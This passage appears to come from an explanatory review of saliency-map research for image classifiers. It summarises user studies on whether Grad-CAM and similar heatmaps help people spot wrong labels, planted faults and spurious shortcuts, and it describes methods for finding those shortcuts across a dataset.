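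Colin and colleagues think the maps failed for the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf is clear enough, but one that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show what about the ear matters, since both species have ears. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes of each task, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

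The fox result is the most relevant here because it comes from ResNet50. People usually apply Grad-CAM at that network's last layer, where it is exact, so an inaccurate account of the last step probably doesn't explain why the maps didn't help the participants. A contrastive map of one fox against the other might have helped more, but Colin and colleagues didn't test one.

They also found that methods with good deletion scores were among the least useful in the two tasks where maps helped. Chaszczewicz similarly argues that even a perfect metric wouldn't be enough if people judge maps by eye, because the conclusions they draw also have to be right.

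### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people decide whether to accept a classifier's answer. They showed 320 people photographs with a label and confidence score from ResNet-34, which, like ResNet50, ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and asked whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. One of these, extremal perturbation, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in the class as high as possible.

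A third of the images were correctly labelled photographs, a third were mislabelled ones, and a third were adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make the network fail. These are the average accuracies:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
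| Map of the most prominent object, ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs with that label | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. On ImageNet, similar training photographs helped people significantly more. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with the example of a bee-eater that the network had labelled "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. The training photographs showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern, which this bird lacked.

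The maps look better if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest to match the mix in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were 6 to 8 points better than the rule. But this range includes people whose heatmap didn't depend on the classifier, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

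People did worse than the automatic rule on dog breeds, with or without heatmaps, probably because few of them could tell the breeds apart. Seeing similar training photographs raised their accuracy slightly above the rule's, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that examples are often more useful than heatmaps. On adversarial dog images, though, every kind of explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label. Examples also did better in a small study with machine learning researchers, where the six who saw them scored 76.67% and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.00%.

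Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found that maps can make wrong predictions look convincing. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. When people saw a bird photo with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Participants didn't see the class names, so they had to rely on the map.

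In a harder task, people saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, again without class names. They had to say which map belonged to the correct class and which to the class the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25%:

| Grad-CAM maps | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, finding the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, finding the network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% |
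| ImageNet, finding the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, finding the network's prediction | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, people identified the network's prediction twice as often as they would have by guessing, but the correct class hardly more often than chance. They learned something about the network's preference from the maps but mistook it for information about the bird. This is expected because the maps show evidence for a class score, and that score can be high for the wrong class.

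An exact map isn't necessarily easy to read, either. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, which always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so people only had to pick the map with the most red. They found the predicted class 50.4% of the time when the network had identified a bird correctly and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. The maps for the most likely classes apparently look too similar to compare by eye.

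*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people can't reliably give the detailed ratings of vague concepts that *HIVE* asks for, and that the study hid numbers which some of the tested methods rely on. These objections concern networks that compare an image with learned example patches. They apply less to the Grad-CAM results in the table, which come from people choosing one of four maps.

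Kim and colleagues' participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. That seems like a lot of accuracy to give up for maps that did little to help them spot errors.

In both studies, people judged whether a label was right, not what the network relied on. Someone who accepts the label "bird" for a photograph of a bird has answered correctly, even if ResNet50 relied only on the leaves in the photograph.

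### Planting a fault

Researchers can test whether people notice when a classifier relies on the wrong evidence by building a network with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. It labelled empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

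The maps generally showed that the classifier relied on the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that was bright on the background and dark on the animal. SSIM, the measure of similarity from the randomization tests, was between 0.44 and 0.70 for most methods but below 0.08 for VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. All methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, which used each method's own map of the empty background. A high score on this second comparison mainly means that adding the animal changed the background part of the map very little.

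It is harder to say whether people would act on such maps. In a separate study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
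| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people noticed that the background network's maps weren't bright where they expected, but their ratings of it varied widely and some still recommended it. They rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective networks from maps. This is a little harsh, because two of the three kinds of map came with a drop from 4 to 2 for the network that relied on the background. But every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how much of the drop the maps caused. It also left out Grad-CAM, the most useful method in the test with huskies and wolves. The study does show that a visible warning doesn't always lead to a firm decision.

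### A known suspect and an unknown one

Checking a classifier for a particular fault is much easier than finding out whether it has any. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on the leaves only has to check whether the map highlights them, and can compare photographs with and without leaves. An auditor with no particular suspicion has to consider every bright region, guess what the network is responding to there, and then decide whether that is a legitimate feature of the class.

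False alarms make the search harder still. Suppose a map is bright over a certain feature 90% of the time if the network depends on that feature and 30% of the time if it doesn't. An auditor who starts with a 50% suspicion of the leaves and sees them light up should now be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%$$

sure. If the auditor instead goes through dozens of features, each with a 2% chance of being a problem, the same bright region raises the probability to only

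$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3} \approx 6\%.$$

The map is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second most alarms are false.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to depend on artificial signals in the images, then examined whether explanations would reveal a signal that the user didn't know about. They tested heatmaps, concept-based methods, and methods that rank the training images by their influence. None was effective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes gave false alarms, indicating reliance on a signal that the network did not use.

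A heatmap doesn't show which feature of a region the classifier uses. If the classifier responds to background blur, for example, even a perfect map could only highlight the background. An auditor would see grass or water there and would probably conclude that the classifier relies on those.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to score this ability for any type of explanation. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain a trace of the problem that a person looking at it would miss. The doubts of Adebayo and colleagues matter more for an auditor who inspects explanations by eye.

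The husky study is consistent with them. Its participants weren't told about the snow, so in a sense they discovered it, but snow is easy to see and name, the network used it consistently, and there were only two classes. Someone who audits all 1000 classes of an ImageNet network has none of these advantages.

### Searching a whole dataset

When a map highlights a patch of leaves, people need to look at many photographs to tell whether the network regularly responds to leaves or did so only in that one. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi examined individual features of a ResNet50 using heatmaps, the photographs that activate each feature most strongly, and versions of photographs altered to amplify it. People then judged whether each feature belonged to the object or to its surroundings.

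This addresses the problem with the foxes, because the heatmap shows where the feature is and the other images help people see what it is. If the photographs that most strongly activate a bird feature all show leaves, and amplifying the feature produces more leaves, a highlight beside the bird is much easier to interpret. But the network was a robustly trained ResNet50, which learned from images with small changes chosen to cause errors. This training makes amplified features easier to recognize, but it also changes what the network learns, so the results may not hold for the standard PyTorch or Keras weights.

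A feature outside the object may be harmless. The network may respond to leaves without needing them, or the leaves may add too little to change the label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) therefore looked for photographs that contain the suspicious feature but not the object, and checked whether the network still predicted the class. If a picture of leaves without a bird gets the label "jacamar", the leaves are enough by themselves. This is stronger evidence than a bright region on an attention map, although it doesn't show how often the leaves decide the label when a bird is in the picture.

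Other methods group the maps. SpRAy, an earlier technique, clusters the heatmaps of many images so that a person can inspect each cluster for suspicious patterns. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) try to separate shortcuts, which are spurious features the network relies on, from legitimate evidence before grouping. Averaging maps over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images.

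The method compares the network under investigation with two others. The second network learns the same task from data in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. The third learns to predict the shortcut, such as whether the background is land or water. For each image, the method divides the three heatmaps into regions and ranks the regions by brightness. It then correlates the first and third networks' rankings after removing from each what the second network's ranking can predict. A high correlation means that the heatmaps of the investigated network and the shortcut network highlight the same regions, beyond what the legitimate task explains.

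The correlation is a sum with one term per region, so it can be drawn as a map. For $R$ regions, with $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ as the standardized remainders in region $i$,

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{R-1} \sum_{i=1}^{R} z_{1,i} \, z_{2,i}.$$

Suppose the remainders for leaves, sky and beak are 1, 0 and −1 in both networks. The products are 1, 0 and 1, and the correlation is $2/2 = 1$. The leaves contribute because both networks rank them higher than expected, and the beak contributes just as much because both rank it lower than expected. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that brightness in their maps does not prove that a region caused the prediction.

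Achara and colleagues applied the method to five datasets with planted correlations, using ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and sorted the resulting maps into eight overlapping groups. In a dataset of aligned faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the suspected shortcut was gender, evidence for the task was concentrated in the hair and evidence for the shortcut lower down. Error rates also differed between the groups. When they estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half, the riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor can therefore use the groups to choose which photographs to look at first.

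Tests that altered the images gave less clear support for the shortcut maps. One dataset combined land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, and 98% of the training birds had the usual background for their kind. Masking an eighth of each test image changed ResNet50's accuracy as follows:

| Masked regions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest evidence for the task | −26.5 points |
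| Random | −8.7 points |
| Strongest evidence for the shortcut | +1.3 points |

The network clearly needed the regions marked as task evidence. Masking the shortcut regions slightly improved its accuracy but widened the gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background by 1.7 points. If the masks had removed the shortcut, the gap should have narrowed. Background is spread over most of the image, so masking an eighth of the image may be too little to remove it.

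Changing the activations inside ResNet50 worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened activations in shortcut regions and strengthened them in task regions, which narrowed the gap by 5.4 points and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. For chest X-rays, where the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex, the same method narrowed the gap by only 0.1 points on average, and results varied widely between training runs.

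The method can reveal several forms of a shortcut, but someone must first name the suspected shortcut and have enough labelled images to train the two additional networks. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidates with other methods that search for groups of images on which the classifier makes many errors. They did not test whether people who see the groups understand a network better than people who see individual maps.
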